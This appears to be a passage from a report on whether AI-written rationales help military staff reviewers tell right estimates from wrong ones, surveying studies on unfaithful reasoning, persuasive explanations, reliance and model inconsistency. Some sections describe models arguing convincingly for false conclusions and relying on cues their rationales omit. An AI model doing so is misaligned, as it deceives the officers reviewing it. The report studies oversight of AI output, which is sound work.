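| No defect in any step (Wang and colleagues) | Four language models, no solution | 67% | 3% | about 21 |
| Labelled faithful (Shen and colleagues) | Two people | 77% | 48% | 1.6 |
| Answer follows from reasoning, passage present (Akimitsu) | One language model with the solution | 69–100% | 70–100% | 0.7–1.4 |

The ranges in the last row cover all the values that the published averages allow. If all the right answers passed, about 70 percent of the wrong ones did too, and if all the wrong answers passed, about 69 percent of the right ones did. The rows come from different tasks and models, so the exact ratios are not comparable, but the gap between a ratio of about 21 and one of at most 1.4 is too wide to ignore. Zhu and colleagues' raters did better on mathematics than on factual questions, and their results lie between these two extremes.

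In the crossing rationale, redoing the arithmetic is a coherence check, and tracing the figures of 15 km/h and two hours to a source is a step check.

### Mathematics, small models and automated judges

The strongest evidence for step checking comes from competition mathematics, where each step is either right or wrong and a capable reader can verify it without other documents. Wang and colleagues also tested a panel of three copies of one model on a second set of traces, which adds science, coding and general reasoning. The panel's score combines the share of faulty steps it caught with the share of good steps it cleared, and random guessing would score about 50. The panel scored 82.3 on the competition problems, which come from the AIME, and 61.5 on the broader set. The sets differ in more than their subjects, but the drop suggests that the AIME result is close to the best that step checking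 can do. There are also only 30 AIME problems, which is a small sample no matter how many times the model attempted each one.

Model size matters most for Advani's figures, which come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models that small make basic mistakes, and larger ones may reach fewer right answers by bad reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, so larger ones could still show a link between unfaithfulness and error. Model size is less of a concern for the economics exam, because its 38 models ranged widely in ability and the more accurate ones lost about as much to the irrelevant passage as the weaker ones. But the coherence figures cover the whole group, so they do not show whether the best models' wrong answers were more or less coherent than the rest.

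Automated judges introduce a different uncertainty. In the economics exam, a second judge agreed with Grok on whether the final answer was correct in 97.6 percent of the responses it regraded. That is little evidence of how reliably either judge recognised coherence, which is harder to judge. The three models that scored steps for Advani agreed well but far from perfectly. Only Shen and colleagues relied on people for their main labels. Their two annotators were experts in how language models reason and went over the traces in several rounds, which a section chief with an order to issue could seldom do.

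## What human reviewers do when they are given a rationale

The panel that separated right from wrong answers so well in the mathematics contest consisted of four language models. At a headquarters the reader is an officer, who usually has less time and may know less about the subject. A rationale can increase reliance, so that the officer accepts more of the model's answers, right or wrong. It can also improve discrimination, so that the officer accepts more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Suppose that reviewers who see only the estimates approve half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, and that adding rationales raises both figures to 75 percent. The staff now approves more estimates, but an approval is still no evidence that an estimate is right.

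### From trust to reliance

Some early work on language models asked people how much they trusted an explanation. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, one such study, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), found that people who saw responses in isolation rated those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading. But a trust rating doesn't show whether the person would accept a wrong answer.

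Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), working with older kinds of AI, found that explanations made people agree with the system more often whether or not it was correct. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found the same with language models and general-knowledge questions. Palod and colleagues report that people in the 2025 study relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

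Both checks make sense for the crossing estimate. If the rationale gave a report number for "two hours", the reviewer could look it up, and if it gave two hours in one line and one hour in another, he would question the estimate. But looking for inconsistencies only helps if wrong answers come with inconsistent rationales. In the economics exam, most of the wrong answers that the irrelevant passage caused came with coherent reasoning.

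### Five ways to present the same answer

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates online because they wanted readers who could follow an explanation but not check the answer themselves. Each participant received eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from JEE-Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants decided whether each answer was correct, and earned three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct decision.

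The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the problem and R1's answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini. The other two groups received explanations written by a different model, DeepSeek V3. One group got a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, and the other got a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be wrong.

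The next table gives the shares of right and wrong answers that each group accepted and the likelihood ratio calculated from them. The last two columns apply the result to the invented model from the earlier example, whose estimates are right 70 percent of the time.

| What readers saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | 70% becomes, if accepted | 70% becomes, if rejected |
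|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 72% | 67% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 75% | 59% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 75% | 62% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 76% | 56% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 77% | 59% |

All the ratios are low. Every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, and a reader's acceptance would raise the probability that an estimate is right by at most seven points. The invented outside check, with a ratio of 3, raised it by more than 17 points. Part of each ratio also reflects what people could tell without a rationale, since those who saw only the answer had a ratio of 1.11.

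Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", but their figures only partly support this. People who saw the trace were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. They accepted almost 15 points more of the right answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones. The description fits the post-hoc explanation better, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. But it also raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14 points, so the ratio of right to wrong acceptances was still higher than with the answer alone.

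In the table, the two-sided explanation, the summary and the trace all led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, though the trace's advantage on wrong answers was just 0.2 points. Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided explanation did both. "False trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3 percent. It was 41.9 to 43.9 percent for the trace, the summary and the post-hoc explanation, and 40.9 percent for the two-sided one. This contradicts their statement that traces and post-hoc explanations increased false trust over the answer alone. They mention the high baseline in a footnote and attribute it to the readers' limited knowledge.

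People made the correct decision 60.4 percent of the time with either the two-sided explanation or the trace. The trace helped them recognise right answers, while the two-sided explanation raised accuracy by about 7 points on both right and wrong answers. A commander who would rather redo a good estimate than act on a bad one might prefer the two-sided explanation, although its readers rejected 32 percent of the right answers, compared with 25 percent for those who saw the trace.

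A list of objections can also mislead, as one of the published examples shows. The problem is an integral, and R1's answer, π²/4 − 2, is correct. The reasons given against it are that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, forget a factor of one half or get a sign wrong, but the answer contains none of these mistakes. A reader who can't do the calculation has no way to tell such warnings from real objections.

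The experiment is too small to rank the five forms, but it gives stronger evidence that all five ratios are low. Each percentage is based on about a hundred decisions, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a 95 percent range of 0.9 to 1.4 for the ratio with the answer alone, 1.1 to 1.7 with the trace and 1.1 to 1.9 with the two-sided explanation. The true ranges are probably wider, because each person made eight of the decisions and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. Half of the decisions about wrong answers therefore concern the same two problems.

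### What readers found helpful

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes in 83 percent of responses for the post-hoc explanation, 72 percent for the two-sided explanation, 64 percent for the summary and 56.5 percent for the trace. The trace is the only one of these texts that R1 wrote on the way to its answer. The post-hoc explanation, which participants most often said helped them, had the weakest connection to R1's reasoning, because it was written by a different model instructed to explain why a given answer was correct.

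People accepted the answer 87 percent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36 percent of the time when they did not. The published rates imply that about 55 percent of the answers were right in the first case and 44 percent in the second. The 51-point gap in acceptance was much larger than the roughly 11-point gap in accuracy, so readers treated a helpful-looking trace as stronger evidence than it was.

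People who found the trace unhelpful made more correct decisions, 66.7 percent against 55.8. Palod and colleagues warn against concluding that the unhelpful traces were better. These readers rejected most of the answers, and most of those answers happened to be wrong.

A section chief may have a similar experience with a draft that makes the enemy's timetable easy to follow. An invented preparation time can produce the pleasant sense of having understood the reserve's march as readily as a documented one.

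### Readers who know the answer

Before they saw the AI's answer, participants also said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The results differ considerably between these groups.

| Share of correct decisions | "I know it" | "Might solve it" | "Cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
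| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the solution did best when shown only the answer, since they could compare it with their own. The 19 students in Zhu and colleagues' test, who could solve many of the problems themselves, showed the same pattern. People who did not know the solution did no better than chance with the answer alone, and every form of explanation helped them somewhat.

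Palod and colleagues recommend the two-sided explanation for people who cannot solve the problem, but in their own figures that group made slightly more correct decisions and showed slightly less false trust with the trace. Neither difference means much. They do not report how many decisions each result is based on, and some of those counts must be small because they deliberately recruited people who would rarely know the solution. Results differed much more between people who knew the solution and people who did not than between most of the explanations.

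An officer's expertise varies within a single estimate. He may be an expert on this enemy's march speeds but have no idea how long it needs to prepare. Like the people who knew the answer, he can reject a bad march figure without any rationale. When he reviews the preparation time, he is in the position of the others, and the rationale may be all he has to judge it by.

### The Army Research Laboratory's experiment

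Most staff estimates concern outcomes that the facts only make probable, whereas an exam problem has a solution that somebody can derive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the U.S. Army's research laboratory that comes closer to such estimates. Half of the 320 people recruited online predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course, from details such as study time, absences and previous failures. The other half predicted whether an adult earned more than a certain income, from details such as age and education.

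Everyone saw these details in a table, together with a prediction from GPT-4o. The model was right in about 67 to 69 percent of the student cases and 72 to 76 percent of the income cases. A quarter of the participants got no explanation. The others got one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style, depending on their group. The text appeared word by word to encourage people to read it. After some practice, each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

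The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.44, meaning that if they had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance nearly half the time). They did affect reliance (p = 0.03). People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The somewhat persuasive style may have had a similar effect, but the evidence is weaker, and reliance declined again with the extremely persuasive style.

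Before collecting the data, Marusich and colleagues predicted that reliance would keep rising and accuracy would keep falling as the explanations became more persuasive, but neither happened. They suggest that people may have found the extreme explanations unconvincing, and their analysis of the texts found exaggerated and manipulative language in them. Military staffs are unlikely to have much trouble with such language, since an officer would notice it at once. Staff writing that follows doctrine is sober and therefore closer to the neutral explanations, which had the clearest effect on reliance.

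People followed a fairly accurate model more often without becoming more accurate themselves, possibly because the expected gain was too small to detect. If a model is right 70 percent of the time, and people follow both its right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often, they gain 3.5 points of accuracy from the right ones and lose 1.5 from the wrong ones, a net gain of 2 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss that. The gain could also disappear if explanations increased reliance more for wrong predictions than for right ones.

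People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. In the groups with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. This suggests that these groups were worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but Marusich and colleagues label the analysis exploratory. They had not planned it in advance, so the pattern needs a new experiment to confirm it.

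People also took much longer to decide after reading an extremely persuasive explanation, even though timing began only once the whole text was on the screen. This matters to a staff under time pressure. Few participants beat the AI. About 30 percent did with the prediction alone and 31 percent with a neutral explanation, compared with 22.5 and 24 percent in the two persuasive groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

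The absence of an effect on accuracy agrees with older research. Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in which explanations of other kinds of AI often improved decisions no more than the prediction alone did. Marusich and colleagues had better results in an earlier experiment that told people how uncertain each prediction was, which people could not learn from the case itself. However, Palod and colleagues describe a study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate.

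Explanations seem to have helped a little in the exam experiment and not at all in this one, perhaps because the tasks differ. A worked solution contains steps that the reader has not seen, and a mistake in one of them can reveal that the answer is wrong. An explanation of why a student will probably pass mostly picks out facts from a table the reader already has. If Guo and colleagues are right, such an explanation offers a careful reader little except a reminder of something he overlooked. A rationale that repeats the intelligence summary in a tidier order is closer to the student case.

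### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

The explanations in the Army experiment were honest in the sense that they supported the model's actual prediction. Other researchers have had models argue for conclusions they knew to be false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) gave people deceptive and honest explanations about misinformation, and reported that the deceptive ones changed people's beliefs more often. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) concluded that large language models help people verify truthfulness except when the models are convincingly wrong.

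A rationale can also weaken a judgment that the reader would have got right without it. The arguments in Palta and colleagues' experiment did this when they narrowed the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers.

These results are relevant even though nobody at a headquarters asks the model to deceive the staff. When the model simply gets the preparation time wrong, it writes a case for the wrong figure without being told to, and the reader is in much the same position as if it had been told to deceive him. That case will probably be weaker than one that researchers, like Ajwani and colleagues, have told a model to argue strongly.

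### Military personnel who distrusted the system

The experiments so far suggest that rationales make people too ready to accept a machine's answer, but the largest study of military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's recommendation. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with 2,015 members of the Israeli military. They tested how a close replica of a decision-support system for selecting targets affected decisions about strikes. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes the abstract in a blog post (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*). The experiments found aversion rather than automation bias, the widely feared tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

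*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay by the University of Haifa law lecturer Shereshevsky (2026), describes an experiment he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. This is very probably the same research. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, again especially when collateral damage was high. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, and Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars often assume it without evidence. He also calls the experiment a single study with clear limits.

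This is serious evidence against the idea that officers will approve whatever a machine produces without scrutiny. The study tested many military personnel on a system that resembled a real one. Anyone who uses experiments with online volunteers to predict that a staff will defer to a language model has to explain why these participants did not.

Aversion can also cause harm. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

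But the Israeli results concern willingness to approve, and the abstract doesn't report how accurately participants distinguished good recommendations from bad ones. People who distrust every recommendation equally have a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as people who trust every recommendation equally. The abstract also reports that explanatory features in the interface reduced aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which may well lead to better discrimination. Yet Shereshevsky describes an increase in reliance, in which detail made people as willing to act on the machine's information as on an officer's. Whether that increase is an improvement or a danger depends on whether the recommendations are good.

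Whether the reviewer has a safe option may also matter. Someone who doubts a proposed strike on a target near civilians has an obvious one, which is to refuse. The officer who reviews the crossing estimate does not, because if he sends it back, the brigade waits on the near bank and the enemy may use the time.

### West Point cadets and the general public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds per picture to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, without a rationale, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and described the adviser either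 as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. The paper gives two sets of rates, 14 percent for cadets against 23 percent for the public and 6.5 against 11.6 percent, but the ratio is similar in both. The cadets switched about as often when the adviser was an AI as when it was a human analyst. They switched more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of cases) than when they read that it was still in testing (4.6 percent), while the public responded almost equally to both descriptions.

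Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust. They think military education and familiarity with AI may explain it, but they do not claim to have proved this. The cadets' attitudes are consistent with that interpretation. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

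A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice round, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, which is hardly better than guessing. People who are usually right have good reason to ignore advice that contradicts them, whatever their training in AI. The public survey also dates from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025, by which time chatbots had given many people direct experience of AI's mistakes.

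The cadets' response to testing is the most encouraging result for a staff, because an adviser's record is evidence that a rationale doesn't provide. In the experiment, however, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than the other. The cadets reasonably trusted the description, but they would have trusted a vendor's unsupported claim in the same way.

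### Agreeing before reading

Kahn and colleagues asked people for their own answer first, so a switch shows that the advice changed their mind. The Army experiment didn't, so its measure of reliance includes everyone who would have made the same prediction without the advice. This doesn't affect the comparison between groups, since people were assigned at random, but it matters to a reviewer who wants to know why he finds a draft convincing.

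Suppose the officer already believes that the reserve needs about six hours. He reads a rationale for six hours, finds it persuasive and approves it. He may attribute his confidence to the rationale, although he had most of it before he started reading. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that readers accept explanations more easily when they match what they expect, so he is likely to check this draft less strictly than one that gave four hours.

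The reviewing officer's agreement with the model is good evidence only if he reached the six-hour estimate independently, and not because he also knows which site the commander prefers. Zhu and colleagues could tell what a rationale added because they also had verdicts that raters gave without it. An officer who has already read the draft usually has no verdict of his own from before he read it.

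### Volunteers and officers

Most of the people in these experiments were online volunteers paid a few dollars, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss the results. Palod and colleagues selected people who could follow the explanation but could not verify the answer. An officer with twenty years' service is in the same position whenever a rationale contains a figure that neither he nor his section can check. His general experience of armoured warfare does not tell him how long this reserve will take on this day, and it may even make the invented figure more convincing, because he knows that such figures are typical.

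The volunteers are a much poorer guide to how often officers would approve a wrong estimate. They stood to lose only 25 cents, and no lives depended on their answers. The two military studies also show that military personnel can be much warier of a machine's advice than the volunteers were. Those studies also differ from staff work, since the cadets were students of about 22 with no experience of command, and the Israeli personnel were deciding on strikes. None of these experiments gave officers rationales for right and wrong staff estimates and counted how many of each they approved, so nobody can yet quantify the likelihood ratio of an officer's approval.

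The experiment also differs from staff work in its proportion of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong on purpose, because readers who accept everything look competent when the model is nearly always right. A staff would not keep using a tool that failed half the time, and with a better tool its reviewers may be less alert than the volunteers were. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has approved forty good estimates in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

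## How far the findings carry over to staff estimates

The researchers knew the answers to most of the questions in these experiments in advance. A staff estimate is a judgment about future events, and the plan built on it may change those events. Some of these differences make a coherent rationale weaker evidence than it was in the experiments, while others help the reviewer.

### Estimates that nobody can score

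In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) separates AI output about the present from output about the future. If a machine misidentifies a vehicle, an officer can in principle discover the mistake and developers can retrain the machine. Validation scores and other reliability measures help least with plans, predictions and assessments of enemy intent, because nobody can know in advance whether these are true, and people may still disagree about them afterwards. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have none.

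The crossing estimate contains some of each. If the reserve moves, it reaches the river at a definite time, and the staff can compare that time with six hours. Whether the enemy commander meant to use the reserve against this crossing is closer to a mystery. If the brigade crosses somewhere else, the staff may never learn what he would have done.

Careful wording can make more estimates scorable. According to War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition*, the Defense Intelligence Agency requires its analysts to assess events, actions or behaviour instead of mental states or beliefs. A staff can later score "the reserve will not pass the road junction before 0800", but not "the enemy intends to hold his reserve back". Even the first estimate goes unscored if it leads the commander to cancel the crossing and the enemy reacts to the cancellation.

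Researchers could count how many wrong answers came with convincing rationales only because they knew which answers were wrong. A staff cannot make the same count for estimates of enemy intent. That doesn't make rationales about intent any worse than those in the experiments, but if reviewers regularly pass bad rationales, their headquarters will take longer to find out.

Pfaff also points out that a failed plan may have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations. So even a perfect check of the rationale can't guarantee that an estimate is right. In the earlier example, the reserve needed two hours to prepare in only four of its last six moves. If the next move is like the earlier ones, two hours is the best single estimate, and it will be right about 67 percent of the time. Verifying every premise and step can't raise that figure. In the mathematics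 contest, by contrast, the answer was right for 99 percent of the traces in which the panel found no defect.

If outcomes are such a poor guide, reviewers have more reason to judge the reasoning in an estimate, but checking whether its premises are true takes evidence from outside the text. Pfaff wants commanders to assess whether people and machines together produce plausible, coherent explanations that suit the context and guide action, and whether feedback leads them to revise those explanations. The feedback is the stronger part of his proposal, because models also write plausible, coherent explanations for wrong answers, even when nobody can score the answer.

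### Different advice from the same prompt

When the evidence supports more than one estimate, a model may write a good case for whichever one it happens to produce. Experiments with simulated crises show that a model's advice can change from one run to the next.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had five models advise the American president in a fictional confrontation with China over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers at a time to the same prompt and compared every pair, using a score that depends more on meaning than on wording. In a separate test of the score, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging the sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They therefore treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance,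 and all five models gave answers that differed this much.

One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73. Both recommended involving the United Nations, but one also called for withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more personnel for now, while the other called for spending 200 million dollars to speed up delivery of automated defence systems and letting crews use flares and sound cannon.

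Part of this variation comes from randomness in how the software picks tokens. Shrivastava and colleagues removed that randomness for four of the models and instead reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. The answers varied less, but still more than a difference in phrasing would explain. They were also more alike when the prompt asked for a response to one specific incident, perhaps because fewer responses were reasonable. Estimating an arrival time is a narrower task than deciding what a president should do, so such estimates may be more stable than these results suggest. The study covered only one type of conflict, and its models are now old.

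*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options reshuffled each time. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

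The instructions called for a short rationale with each answer, so the models were justifying different choices in the same situation. Jensen and colleagues did not grade these rationales. They also had no correct answers or human answers for comparison, so experts might have disagreed just as much. But if a model recommends two incompatible actions, at most one can be the best. If the rationales for both are coherent, the reader cannot use coherence to choose between them.

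*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) contains such a pair from civilian computing. When asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection that most websites use, makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 answered in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both responses scored 9 or above for quality. Contradictions were rare in that study, and the five models answered between 90 and 97 percent of 270 questions consistently. The two studies measured consistency differently, but the contrast suggests that answers vary more when a question calls for judgment, as many staff estimates do.

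An officer who prompts a model once about the crossing might get an answer of two hours of preparation, on the grounds that the reserve moves slowly. A second run might have given one hour, on the grounds that the reserve has been on alert since yesterday. The reviewer sees only the draft that the officer sends forward and does not know that the one-hour answer was nearly as likely.

### Commander's guidance, higher headquarters and yesterday's estimate

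Cue tests add one artificial hint to an exam question. A planning prompt may legitimately contain several possible cues, such as the commander's guidance, the division's view of the enemy and yesterday's estimate. A model therefore has more opportunities to rely on something its rationale does not mention.

But these natural cues are often right, unlike the hints in Young's study. The division's view may rest on intelligence that the brigade doesn't have, and yesterday's estimate is a good guide if nothing has changed overnight. A model that copies either without saying so will often be accurate, so hidden influences probably do less damage to staff estimates than the cue tests suggest. The commander's preference for a site is an exception, because it carries no information about the enemy.

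However, copying can also make one assessment look like two. Suppose the division expects the reserve to need six hours, and the brigade's draft also gives six, apparently calculated from distance, speed and preparation time. If the model chose the preparation time to match the division's figure, the draft only repeats the division's assessment, including any error in it, but the reviewer may take it as confirmation by a second assessment.

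Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of adding two sentences similar to what worried headquarters staff might write. One said that the situation threatened the state's survival, and the other raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together, they increased the share of responses that threatened or used nuclear weapons by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, a Chinese model, but had no significant effect on the other five models. Changing the country that the model was advising had a larger effect. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

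Jensen and colleagues do not call this variation bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of it may be appropriate. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the responses advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Some natural influences therefore appear in the text, although a mention does not prove that the policy determined the answer.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) treats sensitivity to the prompt as an advantage, because users can bring a model's recommendations closer to what they want with simple changes. But a staff estimate drafted this way also reflects the choices of the officer who wrote the prompt, and a reviewer who sees only the draft does not know what those choices were.

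### What the reviewer already knows

Most of the volunteers in the experiments had little besides the question, the answer and the rationale. A section chief has military training, a map, intelligence reports and colleagues to ask, which should make him better at rejecting wrong estimates.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which one team used Donovan, a Scale AI system running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Donovan's first recommendation seemed valid but did not account for resource limits. The team noticed this thirty minutes into the game, and even then one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

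The players found the error by comparing the plan with the resources they had. This supports the view that outside knowledge catches mistakes in a plan that looks good. But it took them half an hour, which is a long time if an enemy reserve may be only six hours away.

A reviewer's outside knowledge does not help if the reviewer overlooks the same thing as the model. In an exercise on 1 July 2025, Army strategists on a basic course proposed policies in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the scenario nor their proposals mentioned Taiwan, and the AI tool Donovan did not prompt them to consider it. The facilitator noticed the omission because he had seen Taiwan disappear from students' proposals after it left the news.

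Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems are incapable of abductive reasoning, by which they mean making inferences about a problem without precedent. A single omission is too little evidence for such a general claim, especially since the trained strategists missed the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both games anecdotal. They do not report whether Donovan gave reasons for its plan, so the first game cannot show whether a rationale would have helped or hindered the team.

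### Review standards written for human authors

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, lists nine tradecraft standards that every analytic product should meet. The sixth is clear and logical argumentation, and the eighth is accurate judgments. A reviewer might hope that a model's draft that clearly meets the sixth will probably meet the eighth too.

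The sixth standard requires a product to be internally consistent and coherently reasoned, which a reviewer can judge by reading it. It also requires the product to rest on relevant intelligence and acknowledge significant contrary information, which the reviewer can check only against the intelligence section's files.

Under the eighth standard, analysts should make the most accurate judgment possible with the information available, and should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. An estimate could therefore meet the standard and still prove wrong, just as Pfaff's plan failed although it was the best one available.

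Nobody has established that well-argued judgments are more accurate, even when humans write them. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify three assumptions behind the directive: that evaluators can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who call the third assumption a "massive institutional bet". They tested the first two and left the third for later research.

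Their experiments suggest that reviewers need training to apply the standards at all. In the first, 41 postgraduate students rated 27 reports, and their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the second, other students first spent up to 45 minutes rating a practice report in small groups, and their agreement was 0.61 on the ten reports that had three raters. The samples were so small that neither result rules out zero agreement. The second experiment also used the reports that had caused the most disagreement in the first, so some improvement was likely even without the practice. A companion study, *Better together*, concludes that people need to work together to use the standards reliably.

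A human analyst who writes a clear, consistent and well-supported argument has usually had to read the reports and think about them. This work should also improve the judgment, so a good argument is at least some reason to trust it. A language model can write just as clearly without that work, so even if a study found that well-argued human products were more accurate, a headquarters could not assume the same of a model's drafts.

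*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapts the nine standards into a scorecard for AI systems. According to *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), designs based on the scorecard made operators see a system as more trustworthy but did not guarantee better results.

ODNI's newer rules on AI do not fill the gap. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* refers analytic bias back to ICD 203. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines* describes a further standard, on citing AI-generated reports. A reader can learn from such a citation that a model was involved, but not what influenced the model.

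Other parts of ICD 203 are more useful to the reviewer of a model's draft. The directive warns analysts about the influence of existing judgments and policy preferences, which covers both yesterday's estimate and the commander's favourite site. It also requires them to separate intelligence from assumptions and judgments, and to explain what follows if an assumption is wrong. The crossing rationale gives both the distance and the preparation time as plain numbers, without marking the preparation time as an assumption. A draft that met the requirement might read, "We assume two hours of preparation. If the reserve needs only one, there is no margin." That would direct the reviewer to the right figure to check, even if the model had not reached its estimate in the way the draft implies.

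### Four kinds of claim in one estimate

An estimate usually combines reported facts, calculations, inferences about the enemy and an overall likelihood. A coherent rationale has a different value for each.

The distance of 60 km is a reported fact. A coherent rationale can show that the draft uses the same distance throughout and, if it gives a source, where to look it up. It cannot show that the distance is right or that the source exists. The section chiefs at Fort Polk had this problem with control measures that had invented names. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test questions based on military doctrine, models were more reliable at identifying the facts in a scenario than at weighing them and deciding what to do. This is some reason to trust a draft's facts more than its judgments when the facts were in the prompt.

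Readers may not notice that a source is missing. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model responses to scenarios such as whether to engage a hostile ship or retreat from it. On five-point scales, average ratings were between 3.4 and 4.2 for plausibility and for how well the response supported action, but 2.43 for how openly it conveyed its sources, assumptions and reasoning. Agreement between raters was low on every scale, so these averages are only a rough guide.

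The rationale is most useful for the march time of four hours, which is a calculation. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan guessed movement times in a wargame in May 2025 instead of calculating them. Newer products can often pass such calculations to a separate program, so this fault may be out of date, but either way a reviewer who sees the distance and the speed can do the division himself.

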